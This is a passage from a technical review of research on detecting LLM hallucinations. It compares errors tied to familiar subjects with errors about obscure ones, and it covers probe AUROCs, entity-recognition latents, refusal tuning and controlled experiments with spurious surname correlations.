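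The labels also tend to class confident errors as associated hallucinations. Without a name to work from, the model will probably spread its probability over many common names. The divergence will then be large if the normal prediction was concentrated on one name, and small if it was already spread over the same common ones. The labels therefore partly explain why the output distributions of correct answers and associated hallucinations had low entropy (little spread), while those of unassociated hallucinations had high entropy. The same selection could exaggerate the effects of corrupting the last token, since a concentrated prediction can change more.

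A related measurement has the same limitation. For each layer, Cheang and colleagues calculated the vector that attention carries from the subject to the last prompt token, summed over all heads and subject tokens. In the middle layers, the vector's norm was large for correct answers and associated hallucinations and consistently smaller for unassociated ones. This is a good reason to be cautious about methods like Yuksekgonul and colleagues' SAT Probe, which treat strong attention to the subject as a sign of a correct answer. But the measurement adds little evidence about the recall path, because the labels already select for strong dependence on that attention.

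### Subject states and popularity

The subject's own hidden states provide better evidence, because the labels do not directly determine them. The first version of *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports the average norm of these states in Llama as a ratio to the norm for correct answers. The ratio was 0.99 for associated hallucinations. For unassociated hallucinations, it was 0.96 at the first layer and fell to about 0.95 in layers 10 to 15.

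These differences are small, and part of the gap exists at the first layer, before most of the enrichment, so some of it may come from the tokens that make up unusual names. A second measurement relates more directly to stored knowledge. Cheang and colleagues calculated the share of an MLP's input that lies in the directions to which its output weights respond most strongly. This share was similar for associated hallucinations and correct answers, but significantly lower for unassociated hallucinations in both models. They interpret this to mean that during training the models learned good representations of the people in the correct answers and associated hallucinations, but not of those in the unassociated ones.

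Popularity probably explains most of this. Cheang and colleagues used monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a person appears in the training text, and divided the subjects into three groups. The results for Llama in the lowest and highest groups follow.

| Subjects | Correct | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least viewed | 5% | 1% | 94% |
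| Most viewed | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated hallucinations account for about 1% of all errors about the least viewed people. Among the most viewed, they account for 29%, so most errors there are still unassociated. Cheang and colleagues warn that if users mostly ask about well-known subjects, associated hallucinations could make up a substantial part of the errors they encounter. These shares come from one fairly small model and four relations, and a model with more stored knowledge might have a different mix.

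Popularity also complicates the comparison of hidden states. Associated hallucinations mostly concern well-known people and unassociated ones mostly obscure people, so a difference between the two groups may only reflect how familiar the subject is, rather than whether the model used its knowledge to answer the question. Comparing the two kinds of error within the most viewed group would help separate these explanations, but Cheang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

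### Hidden states at the last prompt token

Cheang and colleagues measured how similar the hidden states at the last prompt token are within each category. In early layers, the average cosine similarity was about 0.9 for all three categories. By layer 25 of Llama's 32, it had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations.

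They attribute this to how much subject information reaches the last token. The same few templates initially shape all these states. If a lot of subject information arrives, it pushes the states in different directions because the subjects differ, but if little arrives, the template continues to dominate and the states stay close together.

They also measured how well the categories separate, using the silhouette coefficient. For each hidden state, let a be its average distance to the other states in its own category and b its average distance to the states in the other category. The state's coefficient is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. The average over all states lies between −1 and 1, and is high when the categories are well separated and close to 0 when they overlap.

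| Comparison with correct answers | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unassociated hallucinations | 0.397 | 0.327 |
| Associated hallucinations | 0.002 | −0.001 |

The Davies-Bouldin index, for which lower values mean better separation, gave the same result. In Llama, it was 0.93 for unassociated hallucinations and 14.22 for associated ones.

A silhouette near 0 means that associated hallucinations do not form a cluster of their own, but a linear probe might still detect them. The silhouette depends on distances over all of the roughly 4,000 numbers in a hidden state, whereas a linear probe can use one direction and ignore the rest. Suppose that each number varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and that the averages for true and false answers differ in only one number, by four standard deviations. A typical distance would be about √8,000 ≈ 89.44 within a group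 and √8,016 ≈ 89.53 between groups, giving a silhouette of 0.001. A probe that read only that one number would have an AUROC of 0.998.

The overlap that Cheang and colleagues found between associated hallucinations and correct answers is compatible with anything from no usable signal to an excellent one. Only a trained detector can show how much signal there is. Theirs did somewhat better than chance on associated hallucinations, so the two groups are not identical.

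### What the four relations could explain

Cheang and colleagues pooled the four relations in these comparisons, so the mix of relations could affect the clustering. Some relations may well be harder for a model than others. If one relation produced most of the unassociated hallucinations, their hidden states would look alike partly because their prompts shared a template.

To illustrate how large this effect could be with invented numbers, suppose two states have a cosine of 0.8 if they share a template and 0.1 if they do not. In a category with equal numbers from all four relations, a quarter of random pairs share a template, so the average cosine is 0.28. In a category with 70% from one relation and 10% from each of the others, 52% of pairs share one, so the average is 0.46. The difference of 0.18 is about 60% of the reported gap between 0.2 and 0.5, without any difference in how much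 the model knows about the subjects.

An uneven mix of relations could also raise the silhouette score, because correct answers and unassociated hallucinations would then tend to involve different kinds of question. Dubanowska and colleagues found a similar problem in RAGTruth, where a detector could do well by recognising the task. The results for associated hallucinations would fit this explanation only if their mix of relations resembled that of correct answers, which is possible but not obvious. Repeating the measurements within each relation would settle this, but Cheang and colleagues do not report them. The mix of relations cannot easily explain the popularity results, so it is at most a partial explanation.

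An answer can also be partly right. If the model gives the correct month of a famous person's birth but the wrong day, the whole answer is false, and it probably depends strongly on the subject. But if the month comes first, the model chose correctly at the last prompt token, so the hidden state there should look like that of a correct answer. The mistake happens a token or two later. Cheang and colleagues attribute associated hallucinations to spurious associations, but they did not check whether the wrong answers often occur with their subjects in training text. Some of these hallucinations may come from incomplete recall rather than a misleading association like the one between Obama and Chicago.

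The interventions are good evidence that some false answers depend on the subject about as strongly as correct ones do, and at similar stages of processing. They don't show that the same attention heads or MLP neurons produce both, and they don't rule out a small difference between true and false answers within that shared process.

### How the conclusion changed between versions

Cheang and colleagues made stronger claims in the first version of their paper, released in October 2025. They wrote that language models "do not encode truthfulness" in their hidden states, but only patterns of knowledge recall, and that associated hallucinations leave "no internal cues" to distinguish them from correct answers. They published the final version in July 2026, in the Findings of that year's conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. In it, they say that internal states "primarily"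 reflect recall, and they allow for "limited internal cues". They also say that detectors work "most reliably" on answers detached from the input, whereas they first said that detectors succeed "only" on those answers.

The counts in the three categories and the main detector scores are the same in both versions. The final version adds further checks, including the silhouette values, but none of them required a weaker claim. The weaker claim describes the original results better, because a detector that beats chance on associated hallucinations must be using some difference between them and correct answers, but that difference need not be a signal of truth.

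### Signals that the model knows the subject

If hidden states mainly reflect recall, the model should have internal signals for whether it knows a subject at all. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) looked for these signals with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is called a latent, and many latents respond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic.

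Ferrando and colleagues asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They then searched for latents that were active at the last token of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse. The latents that best separated the two groups did so for all four types of entity and lay in the middle layers. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another to "Michael Joordan" and the invented film "20 Angry Men".

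To test whether these latents influence behaviour, they steered the models by adding a large multiple of a latent's direction to the hidden state. Steering with the unknown-entity latent made the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and even one about a well-known basketball player. Steering with the known-entity latent made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it would normally have declined to answer questions about. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

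Steering also changed recall. The unknown-entity latent reduced later heads' attention to the name, particularly in the heads that extract attributes, and the known-entity latent increased it. This suggests how an associated hallucination might arise. The latents indicate whether the model knows something about Obama, but not whether it knows his birthplace. Recognising his name would therefore increase attention to it and make the model less likely to decline to answer, even if the heads extracted the wrong city.

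Anthropic's work on its own model Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to support this. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the model's internal computations. According to a forum post titled *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, they found that the model declines to answer by default and that "known entity" features suppress this response. Such a model would be prone to errors about familiar names, because recognising a name would remove the tendency to decline even if the model lacked the particular fact.

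Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, give reasons to doubt that single latents control whether a model declines to answer in normal operation. They reproduced the steering effect in the smaller Gemma 2 chat model, where steering raised the share of questions about unknown entities left unanswered from 33% to 79%. But steering pushes a latent far beyond the values it takes on ordinary text. When they set the unknown-entity latent to a high value within its natural range, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

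They also paired questions about known and unknown entities and copied the latent's natural value from the unknown entity to the known one. This reproduced only 12% of the normal difference in how often the model declined to answer, and the figure for the known-entity latent was 5%. Neither effect was clearly different from zero.

Another of their tests better supports subject enrichment. They asked the same question with a common name ("What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?") and with a rare alias ("What genre is BFP4F?"). Over 500 such pairs, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. Copying the entire hidden state from the common name to the alias raised it by 10.6 points, nearly the whole gain, while copying only the known-entity latent had no effect (−0.2 points). So the information needed for recall is present at the subject's last token, but not in that one latent.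 Ferrando and colleagues' attention results also come from steering, so they show what the latents can do, but not necessarily what they do when the model recalls a fact unaided.

Che and Li computed a direction straight from the hidden states by subtracting the average state for known entities from the average for unknown ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, giving a known entity the value that unknown entities naturally have along this direction reproduced 89% of the difference in declining to answer, but removing the direction from an unknown entity eliminated only 7%. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%. Knowledge of a subject is therefore easy to detect in hidden states, but models differ in how they use it.

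Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a latent that predicts errors rather than unknown names. In the chat version of an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, they compared latent activations at a token just before correct and wrong answers, excluding refusals. The best latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or unexplained matters, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. It probably reflects uncertainty, so it may be poor at detecting errors that the model makes with confidence. The researchers did not separate errors of ignorance from errors about familiar subjects, so the 0.73 does not show how well the latent detects confident errors.

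### Failures late in recall

Errors about familiar subjects could also come from a fault late in the recall process. According to Ferrando and colleagues, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed two mechanisms for false answers. In one, the early MLPs don't enrich the subject enough, which resembles an unassociated hallucination. In the other, the upper layers fail to extract the correct attribute, which could produce an associated hallucination.

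The second mechanism fits Cheang and colleagues' results, since the model would still enrich the subject and send its information to the last token. But the errors it produces could be easier to detect. If extraction fails in a recognisable way, for example because two attributes compete, the late layers could contain a trace of the failure. There may be no trace if the model extracts the more strongly associated attribute without competition.

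*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a possible trace of this kind. The analysis divides a model's internal activity into modules and measures how strongly they are coupled. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, retrieval modules remained active when the model answered falsely, but some were less strongly coupled than for true answers. The largest reported drop in coupling was between a module for geopolitical trivia and one for Wikipedia facts (−0.74, p = 2 × 10⁻⁶).

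This correlation does not come from an intervention, and it covers all kinds of false answers. The weaker coupling could come mainly from questions about which the model knew little. It would count against Cheang and colleagues' account only if it also appeared in errors that depend strongly on the subject.

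## Detection tests with the two kinds of error scored separately

Cheang and colleagues also trained and scored detectors on each kind of error separately, to see whether the detectors could tell associated hallucinations from correct answers despite the overlap in hidden states. On Llama-3-8B, their best detector had an AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated hallucinations and 0.69 on associated ones.

### The detectors and their scores

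For each kind of error, detectors were trained on 1,000 correct and 1,000 false answers and tested on 200 of each, across five random splits. The detectors for associated hallucinations were therefore trained on the same kind of error they had to find. A developer who trains on an ordinary mix of errors would not have this advantage.

Three of the detectors were probes. One read the final-layer hidden state at the last prompt token, another read the hidden states at the subject's last token in three consecutive layers, and the third read the attention weights from the last prompt token to the subject in all layers. Of the two simpler detectors, one used the probability of the answer's tokens and the other used the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. In a separate test with 200 answers per category, Cheang and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt and measured how well the five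 agreed.

The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3-8B, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper has them.

| Detector | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.69 (0.66–0.72) | 0.93 (0.92–0.95) |
| Subject state | 0.65 (0.63–0.67) | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 (0.53–0.63) | 0.92 (0.89–0.95) |
| Token probability | 0.49 (0.48–0.50) | 0.86 (0.85–0.87) |
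| Subject popularity | 0.48 (0.47–0.49) | 0.87 (0.86–0.88) |
| Agreement of five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Mistral-7B-v0.3 showed the same gap. The last-token probe scored 0.63 on associated and 0.92 on unassociated hallucinations, and agreement between samples scored 0.62 and 0.84. Two other Mistral results are uncertain because the paper's main results and appendix disagree. Subject states scored 0.57 and 0.81 in the main results but 0.59 and 0.89 in the appendix. Popularity scored 0.52 and 0.84 in the main results but 0.57 and 0.81 in the appendix. The appendix figures for popularity match the main figures for subject states, so a row may be mislabelled. Both detectors do much worse on associated hallucinations with either set of figures.

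### What each detector assumes

The subject-state detector comes from Gottesman and Geva's *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (2024). To estimate how much a model knows about a subject before it writes anything, they prompted it with "This document describes" followed by a name, and took the hidden states at the name's last token from three layers about three quarters of the way through the network. They scaled and averaged these states, then trained a linear probe with a sigmoid output to predict the share of questions about the subject that the model would answer correctly. The data covered 3,472 subjects with about five questions each, and no subject appeared in both the training and test sets.

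Across six models, the probe's predictions correlated with the model's accuracy on each subject at 0.58 to 0.68. The correlation for Wikipedia page views was only 0.25 to 0.32, so the hidden state for a subject contains much more than information about its fame. Training Llama 2 on Wikipedia articles about certain subjects also raised the probe's scores for those subjects, while scores for others tended to fall. This is good evidence that the probe responds to what the model has learned.

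But Gottesman and Geva predicted average accuracy for a subject, not whether a single answer was correct. One of the models they tested, Pythia 12B, correctly answered about two thirds of 12 questions about George Washington. A detector that uses only his name must give all 12 answers the same score, so its AUROC on them is exactly 0.5. In Cheang and colleagues' prompts, the relation comes before the subject, so the subject's state can also reflect the question. Even so, the probe can mostly detect whether the model has learned a lot about the person, and for associated hallucinations the model usually has.

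The attention detector follows the SAT Probe of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, which assumes that a model attends strongly to the subject when it can answer correctly. The probe is a logistic regression on the attention weights from the last prompt token to the words that constrain the answer, with one input per attention head (1,024 for Llama-2 7B). It predicted errors about as well as the model's own confidence and better than popularity did, and combining attention with confidence usually worked best. The attention weights also predicted how popular basketball players were, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65, so some of the probe's success may come from recognising well-known names. Yuksekgonul and colleagues observed that the model sometimes attended to the constraints and still answered wrongly, and concluded that attention could not explain every failure. Associated hallucinations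 fit this pattern, since Cheang and colleagues defined them by their dependence on attention to the subject.

Token probability can help detect errors if a model is less confident when it is wrong, and popularity can help if the model is wrong more often about obscure subjects. Associated hallucinations are confident answers about mostly well-known people, so neither signal helps detect them. Both signals have AUROCs slightly below 0.5. Token probability on Mistral scored 0.457, with an interval of 0.453 to 0.461, so associated hallucinations tended to be slightly more probable than correct answers.

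Detecting hallucinations by agreement between samples assumes that a model without a stored answer will invent a different one each time. A strong association should instead produce the same wrong answer repeatedly. The score of 0.62 suggests that associated hallucinations vary somewhat more than correct answers, although token probability shows no such difference, possibly because some answers, such as partly right birth dates, begin with a high-probability token and vary later.

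### What an AUROC of 0.69 allows

On Llama, the last-token probe separates associated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.691 (confidence interval 0.660 to 0.722). The interval is well above 0.5, so the hidden states contain some information that distinguishes the two groups, but the signal is weak. If the scores for both groups followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.691 would put their averages about 0.7 standard deviations apart, compared with about 2.1 for the AUROC of 0.935 on unassociated hallucinations.

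The interval also covers only the variation between five splits of the same data. Each split used 1,200 of Llama's 1,406 associated hallucinations, so the splits shared most of their examples. Scores for other relations or other models could easily fall outside the interval, as Mistral's 0.63 does.

The way Cheang and colleagues labelled the errors could itself produce a weak signal that does not reflect correctness. By definition, all associated hallucinations depend on the subject more than the average correct answer does. Suppose that half of the correct answers fall below this average, and that the other half have the same distribution of dependence as the associated hallucinations. A detector that measured only dependence on the subject, and treated stronger dependence as a sign of error, would rank every associated hallucination above the lower half of the correct answers and do no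 better than guessing against the upper half. Its AUROC would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

By this calculation, the labels alone could account for the whole 0.69, but probably account for only part of it. Attention to the subject should be closely related to dependence on it, yet the attention probe reached only 0.58. The last-token probe could also use other cues, such as the type of question. Because the final layer's state determines the probability of every next token, the probe could learn that answers beginning with certain common first names are often wrong.

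To isolate a signal of correctness, researchers would have to compare associated hallucinations with correct answers that match them in question type, popularity of the person asked about, and dependence on the subject. Cheang and colleagues do not report such a comparison, so although their result rules out a strong signal for this probe, it doesn't establish that the weak signal is related to correctness.

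### How a pooled score hides the weak part

*Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination detection, treats a detector's score as depending on both the method and the benchmark. The benchmark matters partly because its mix of errors affects the pooled AUROC, which is the average of the AUROCs for each kind of error, each weighted by that kind's share of the false answers.

Associated hallucinations make up 16% of Llama's errors in Cheang and colleagues' data. With the last-token scores for each kind, the pooled AUROC would be

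0.16 × 0.691 + 0.84 × 0.935 = 0.896.

This is only an illustration, because the formula strictly applies to a single detector and the two scores come from separately trained probes. Still, the total barely reflects the poor performance on about one error in six.

The pooled score would still be high if associated hallucinations were more common. They make up 29% of errors among the most viewed subjects, and the same calculation gives 0.864 there. The real score for those subjects could be lower, because popularity alone separates unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87, and it would be much less useful within a group of well-known people.

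A single probe for both kinds of error would probably do worse than these figures suggest. Cheang and colleagues also trained detectors on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, some of each kind. These detectors were again better at finding unassociated hallucinations than associated ones, but their AUROC for the unassociated ones fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8. Cheang and colleagues attribute the drop to the associated hallucinations in the training set. Some of the drop may also have come from having fewer unassociated examples to train on, since the total number of errors stayed at 1,000.

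### What happens when someone acts on the scores

In practice, it matters how many flagged answers are false. Cheang and colleagues report the last-token probe's sensitivity and specificity on Llama at several thresholds.

| Threshold | Associated: sensitivity | Associated: specificity | Unassociated: sensitivity | Unassociated: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.697 | 0.583 | 0.900 | 0.833 |
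| 0.5 | 0.601 | 0.679 | 0.867 | 0.925 |
| 0.9 | 0.433 | 0.771 | 0.838 | 0.963 |

For 100 questions about the most viewed people, Llama's results suggest about 52 correct answers, 14 associated hallucinations and 34 unassociated ones. Among the correct answers and associated hallucinations alone, the probe for associated hallucinations would catch 14 × 0.601 ≈ 8.4 of the 14 hallucinations at a threshold of 0.5, but also flag 52 × (1 − 0.679) ≈ 16.7 correct answers. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that are false, would be 8.4/25.1, or about 34%.

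The warnings would still carry some information. Of these 66 answers, 21% are false, and the share would fall to about 14% among the answers without a warning. But a user who discarded every flagged answer would lose about a third of the correct ones.

The same calculation for the probe trained on unassociated hallucinations gives a precision of about 88%. A user who ran both probes would catch at least about 38 of the 48 false answers and wrongly flag at most about 21 of the 52 correct ones, for a precision of roughly 65% or higher. These figures are illustrative, because the sensitivity and specificity come from test sets that covered people at all levels of popularity.

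### Training the model to decline

Refusal tuning trains the model itself to decline questions it would get wrong. Cheang and colleagues paired 1,000 false answers with refusals in ten wordings, and kept the model's original answers for 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. They trained one version of Llama to refuse unassociated hallucinations and another to refuse associated ones, then tested both on 200 new questions from each category.

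Llama trained on unassociated hallucinations refused 82% of the questions that had produced such errors. It also refused 28% (56 of 200) of the questions that had produced associated hallucinations and 29.5% (59 of 200) of those it had answered correctly, so it was no more likely to decline when its answer had been an associated hallucination than when it had been correct. It seems to have learned to decline questions about people it had stored little information about, and sometimes to have applied this to people it had stored more about.

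Training on associated hallucinations worked poorly even for that kind of error. The model refused 33% of new questions that had produced associated hallucinations and 23.5% of those that had produced unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the hidden states behind associated hallucinations, which they say are too varied to give the model a common pattern to learn. The training adjusted only small adapters and went through the 2,000 examples once, so the low refusal rate may also partly reflect too little training.

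Refusal tuning also changes which errors remain. If the version trained on unassociated hallucinations had the same refusal rates on 100 questions about the most viewed people, it would answer about 53 of them, with about 37 correct answers, 10 associated hallucinations and 6 unassociated ones. Accuracy on the answered questions would rise from 52% to 69%. The model would make fewer errors, but associated hallucinations, which probes detect poorly, would make up 62% of them, up from 29% before training.

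### Limits of the test

The main probe uses one position in one layer, and other layers might contain a stronger signal. Aiersilan found that probes on Llama-3.1-8B did best near layer 14 of 32 on TruthfulQA, although the model was reading supplied answers. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026), the best layers for detecting wrong answers were 30 and 31 in mathematics, but 14 to 16 in history and counting. The final layer is therefore not an obvious choice for factual questions. Cheang and colleagues also did not test the hidden states of answer tokens, which might contain a separate signal of correctness.

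The training set may also be too small. A linear probe on a final-layer state has about 4,000 weights, so it can fit 2,000 training answers almost perfectly even if much of what it learns is noise. The scores suggest that something like this happened. About 30% of the associated hallucinations scored below 0.1 and 43% above 0.9, so nearly three quarters received extreme scores, which were often wrong. With such weak evidence, a well-calibrated probe would have given most of these answers middling scores. More examples or a stronger penalty on large weights might raise the AUROC, but nobody has measured by how much. Only 1,406 associated hallucinations were available for Llama, so a much larger training set would require new prompts.

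Cheang and colleagues also tested only four relations and two fairly small models. They acknowledge that their results do not cover long texts, commercial models or reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A reasoning model might contradict its first association in a later step and leave a trace of the conflict, or it might build a longer argument on the wrong association. The researchers did not ask the models to state their confidence, so the results do not apply to detectors based on stated confidence.

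### Other studies that score errors by kind

No published study appears to have repeated these tests with the same two categories. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) came closest in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. They re-evaluated 14 detection and mitigation methods on two models and sorted wrong answers by the model's behaviour. They reworded each question up to 30 times and varied the instructions and decoding settings. If the model gave the correct answer under any of these conditions, they called the original error a semantic illusion. If it never did but expressed uncertainty at some point, they put the error in a separate category and did not count it as a hallucination. They called the remaining errors confabulations.

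In Kim and colleagues' study, the detection methods flagged expressed uncertainty more often than either kind of confident error. This broadly agrees with Cheang and colleagues' finding that detectors do best when the model shows signs of not knowing. Kim and colleagues also found that internal signals were more informative than output signals for confabulations. Similarly, hidden states outperformed token probability on associated hallucinations in Cheang and colleagues' test.

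The categories do not match, however. If a model says Obama was born in Chicago but answers Honolulu when someone rewords the question, the error is a semantic illusion. If its association between Obama and Chicago produces the wrong answer under every wording, the error is a confabulation, as is a confident invention about an unknown person. Associated hallucinations could therefore fall into either category, so Kim and colleagues' results cannot confirm the AUROC of 0.69.

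Their survey of the field may explain why there are few replications. Only 35% of the hallucination papers they reviewed from five major conferences defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they asked, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

Scores in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* also varied with the type of error. One measure based on hidden states and another based on attention had AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.96 on irrelevant answers and 0.83 on incomplete ones, but responded poorly to incoherent text. A different hidden-state measure detected incoherent text almost perfectly. None of these error types corresponds to an associated hallucination, but the results support reporting a separate score for each kind of error.

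Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied confident errors that more closely resemble associated hallucinations in *When the Wrong Key Wins*. In one example, a model has to choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician who had the label Warner Bros. Records and was not associated with the All-Stars. The second clue excludes Clapton, but the model chooses him anyway, possibly because it links him more strongly to the label.

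They tested this explanation on ScientistQA, a set of questions with two candidate answers, by neutralising one key phrase at a time and measuring how far the model's preference shifted. The average effect was 0.453 for 454 wrong answers and 0.500 for 612 correct ones. Strong associations thus influenced both groups, and the strength of that influence did not distinguish wrong answers from correct ones. This supports Cheang and colleagues' account with a different method and different questions. Phrases pulled towards opposite answers more often in wrong answers (19.3% of phrase pairs) than in correct ones (13.7%).

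Their detector uses this competition between clues by removing the most influential phrase and having the model answer again. After a wrong answer, the model often switches to the correct candidate, whereas after a correct answer it usually becomes undecided. On questions whose facts the model knew according to a separate check, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.910.

That is much higher than 0.69, but the tests are too different to compare directly. Tong and colleagues' questions contain several clues and offer two candidate answers. The prompt "The name of the father of … is" offers no candidates and contains only one name, without which there would be nothing to answer. Tong and colleagues' detector also changes the question and runs the model again, so it obtains information that a single set of hidden states may not contain.

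Tong and colleagues distinguish errors in which a misleading clue overrides knowledge the model has from errors in which the model has learned something false. Cheang and colleagues' associated hallucinations could include both. If a model has learned the wrong name for someone's father, it may recall that name just as it would a correct one, and there may be no competing answer for a detector to find.

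## Controlled training and theory: how spurious correlations defeat detectors

The tests described so far used errors that models happened to make, so researchers could only infer what had caused them. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) built the cause into the training data. They trained models on invented people whose surnames correlated with facts about them, and found that detectors, including linear probes, got worse as this correlation grew stronger. The errors they studied concern people who were not in the training data, which is an important difference from a mistake about Obama's birthplace.

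### Invented people with informative surnames

Wang and colleagues generated profiles for 20,000 people, each with a first name, a middle name, a surname and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and the employer's city. Text templates turn the profiles into prose, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell is born in Camden, NJ."

The pretraining text covers the first 10,000 people, with 50 templates for each. For 5,000 of them, Wang and colleagues also wrote 30 question-answer pairs each to teach the models to answer questions. They kept the other 10,000 people for testing. The models went through the text four times in pretraining, so they read about each person in it roughly 200 times. Nobody in this world is more famous than anybody else, unlike in Cheang and colleagues' data, where popularity and type of error were correlated.

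The coefficient ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the spurious correlation. With probability ρ, a preset table determines a person's attribute from their surname. Otherwise, the attribute is chosen at random from all possible values. Wang and colleagues meant this to imitate real patterns, such as the link between surnames ending in "kov" and Russian birthplaces.

The training text contains no false statements about these people, so any false answer a model gives about them must come from what it infers.

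### One surname at ρ = 0 and ρ = 0.9

Suppose there are 200 possible birth cities, each a single token, and the preset table links the surname Howell to Camden. The training text includes Gracie Tessa Howell but not Gracie Yasmin Howell, and someone asks the model where Gracie Yasmin Howell was born.

At ρ = 0, the surname is useless, so the model can answer questions about Gracie Tessa only if it has stored something specific to her full name. It has no such information about Gracie Yasmin, so the best it can do is give each city a probability of 1/200.

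At ρ = 0.9, a Howell comes from Camden with probability 0.9 + 0.1/200 = 0.9005. A model that has learned this pattern will answer "Camden" for Gracie Yasmin with about 90% confidence. The table shows how this affects entropy and perplexity. For a one-token answer, perplexity is 1 divided by the answer's probability.

| Person | Probability of the top city | Entropy (bits) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
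| Gracie Tessa, memorized | about 1 | about 0 | about 1 |
| Gracie Yasmin, ρ = 0 | 0.005 | 7.6 | 200 |
| Gracie Yasmin, ρ = 0.9 | 0.9005 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

At ρ = 0, any reasonable threshold separates the two women. At ρ = 0.9, the gap in perplexity is only 0.1. That gap would still give an AUROC of 1 if it were the same for every name, but a trained model's probabilities vary from name to name, which can easily hide such a small difference.

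The correlation probably affects hidden states in a similar way. When the surname predicts the city for nine Howells out of ten, the model can give all of them a state that leads to "Camden", whether or not the person appeared in its training data. It still has to memorize the exceptions, but for everyone else the state doesn't need to depend as much on the full name. A probe would then have less information for distinguishing people the model has seen from those it hasn't.

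Wang and colleagues checked that their models relied on surnames. As ρ rose, the models' answers about unknown people matched the preset table more often.

### What happened to the detectors

To test detection, Wang and colleagues took 2,000 people from the pretraining text and created strangers by changing people's middle names. They asked the models for everyone's birthplace. A detector had to separate answers about the original people from answers about the strangers.

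They compared five detectors on models that resemble GPT-2. Perplexity, entropy, and entropy over a sliding window of tokens all use token probabilities. The fourth detector is an attention score that summarizes how strongly tokens attend to themselves, and the fifth is a linear probe on hidden states.

Some of these methods worked well at ρ = 0, but their AUROC fell sharply as ρ approached 0.9. Their overall accuracy also fell, as did the share of strangers they caught at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the known people. Wang and colleagues present these results as curves instead of tables, so the size of the drop is hard to compare with Cheang and colleagues' 0.69. It is also somewhat unclear which layer the probe used. Wang and colleagues write in the main text that they chose the layer that did best on the training set, but in an appendix they write that their graphs show layer 21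 as a representative example.

All the detectors also did poorly at high ρ in a model that had already learned from ordinary text. Wang and colleagues continued the pretraining of SmolLM2-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, on a mixture of web pages and the invented profiles, which another model had first rewritten in more natural language. The test used 2,000 people from the training data and 2,000 random strangers. The problem is therefore not limited to models trained only on template sentences.

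The labels in these tests depend on whether the person was in the training data, not on whether the answer was true. Gracie Yasmin has no real birthplace. If Wang and colleagues had generated a profile for her by the same rule, "Camden" would have been correct about nine times in ten at ρ = 0.9. The model's confidence would then be justified, even though the test counts the answer as a hallucination. The label makes sense for a user who wants only answers based on something in the training data. But the experiment shows only that probes lose the ability to distinguish people in the training data from people outside it. It doesn't test whether they can distinguish true answers from false ones.

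This fits the view that probes mainly detect whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge. At ρ = 0, the model needs knowledge of the individual to answer correctly, and a probe can detect that knowledge. At ρ = 0.9, knowledge about the surname is enough to answer correctly for most people, and the model has that knowledge even for individuals it hasn't learned about.

### Refusal tuning makes models decline the wrong questions

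Wang and colleagues also tried to train the models to admit ignorance by adding questions about unseen people to the instruction data, with "I don't know" as the answer. They then tested the models on 5,000 known people and 5,000 unknown ones. They chose the unknown people's names to match the known people's, so that unusual names would not reveal who was unknown.

As ρ increased, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer questions about known people. This happened at every size from about 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues conclude in their abstract that such hallucinations are "immune to model scaling", but the range of sizes is narrow and even the largest model is small.

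Nearly all the accuracy lost on known people came from questions the model declined although it had learned the answers. Wang and colleagues found this in more detailed runs with a medium-sized model, where they counted wrong answers separately from refusals. The model gave almost no wrong answers about known people. This makes sense if the model represents a known Howell and an unknown Howell similarly, because training it to answer questions about the first or decline questions about the second will then affect both. Cheang and colleagues' refusal tuning had a similar problem with associated hallucinations.

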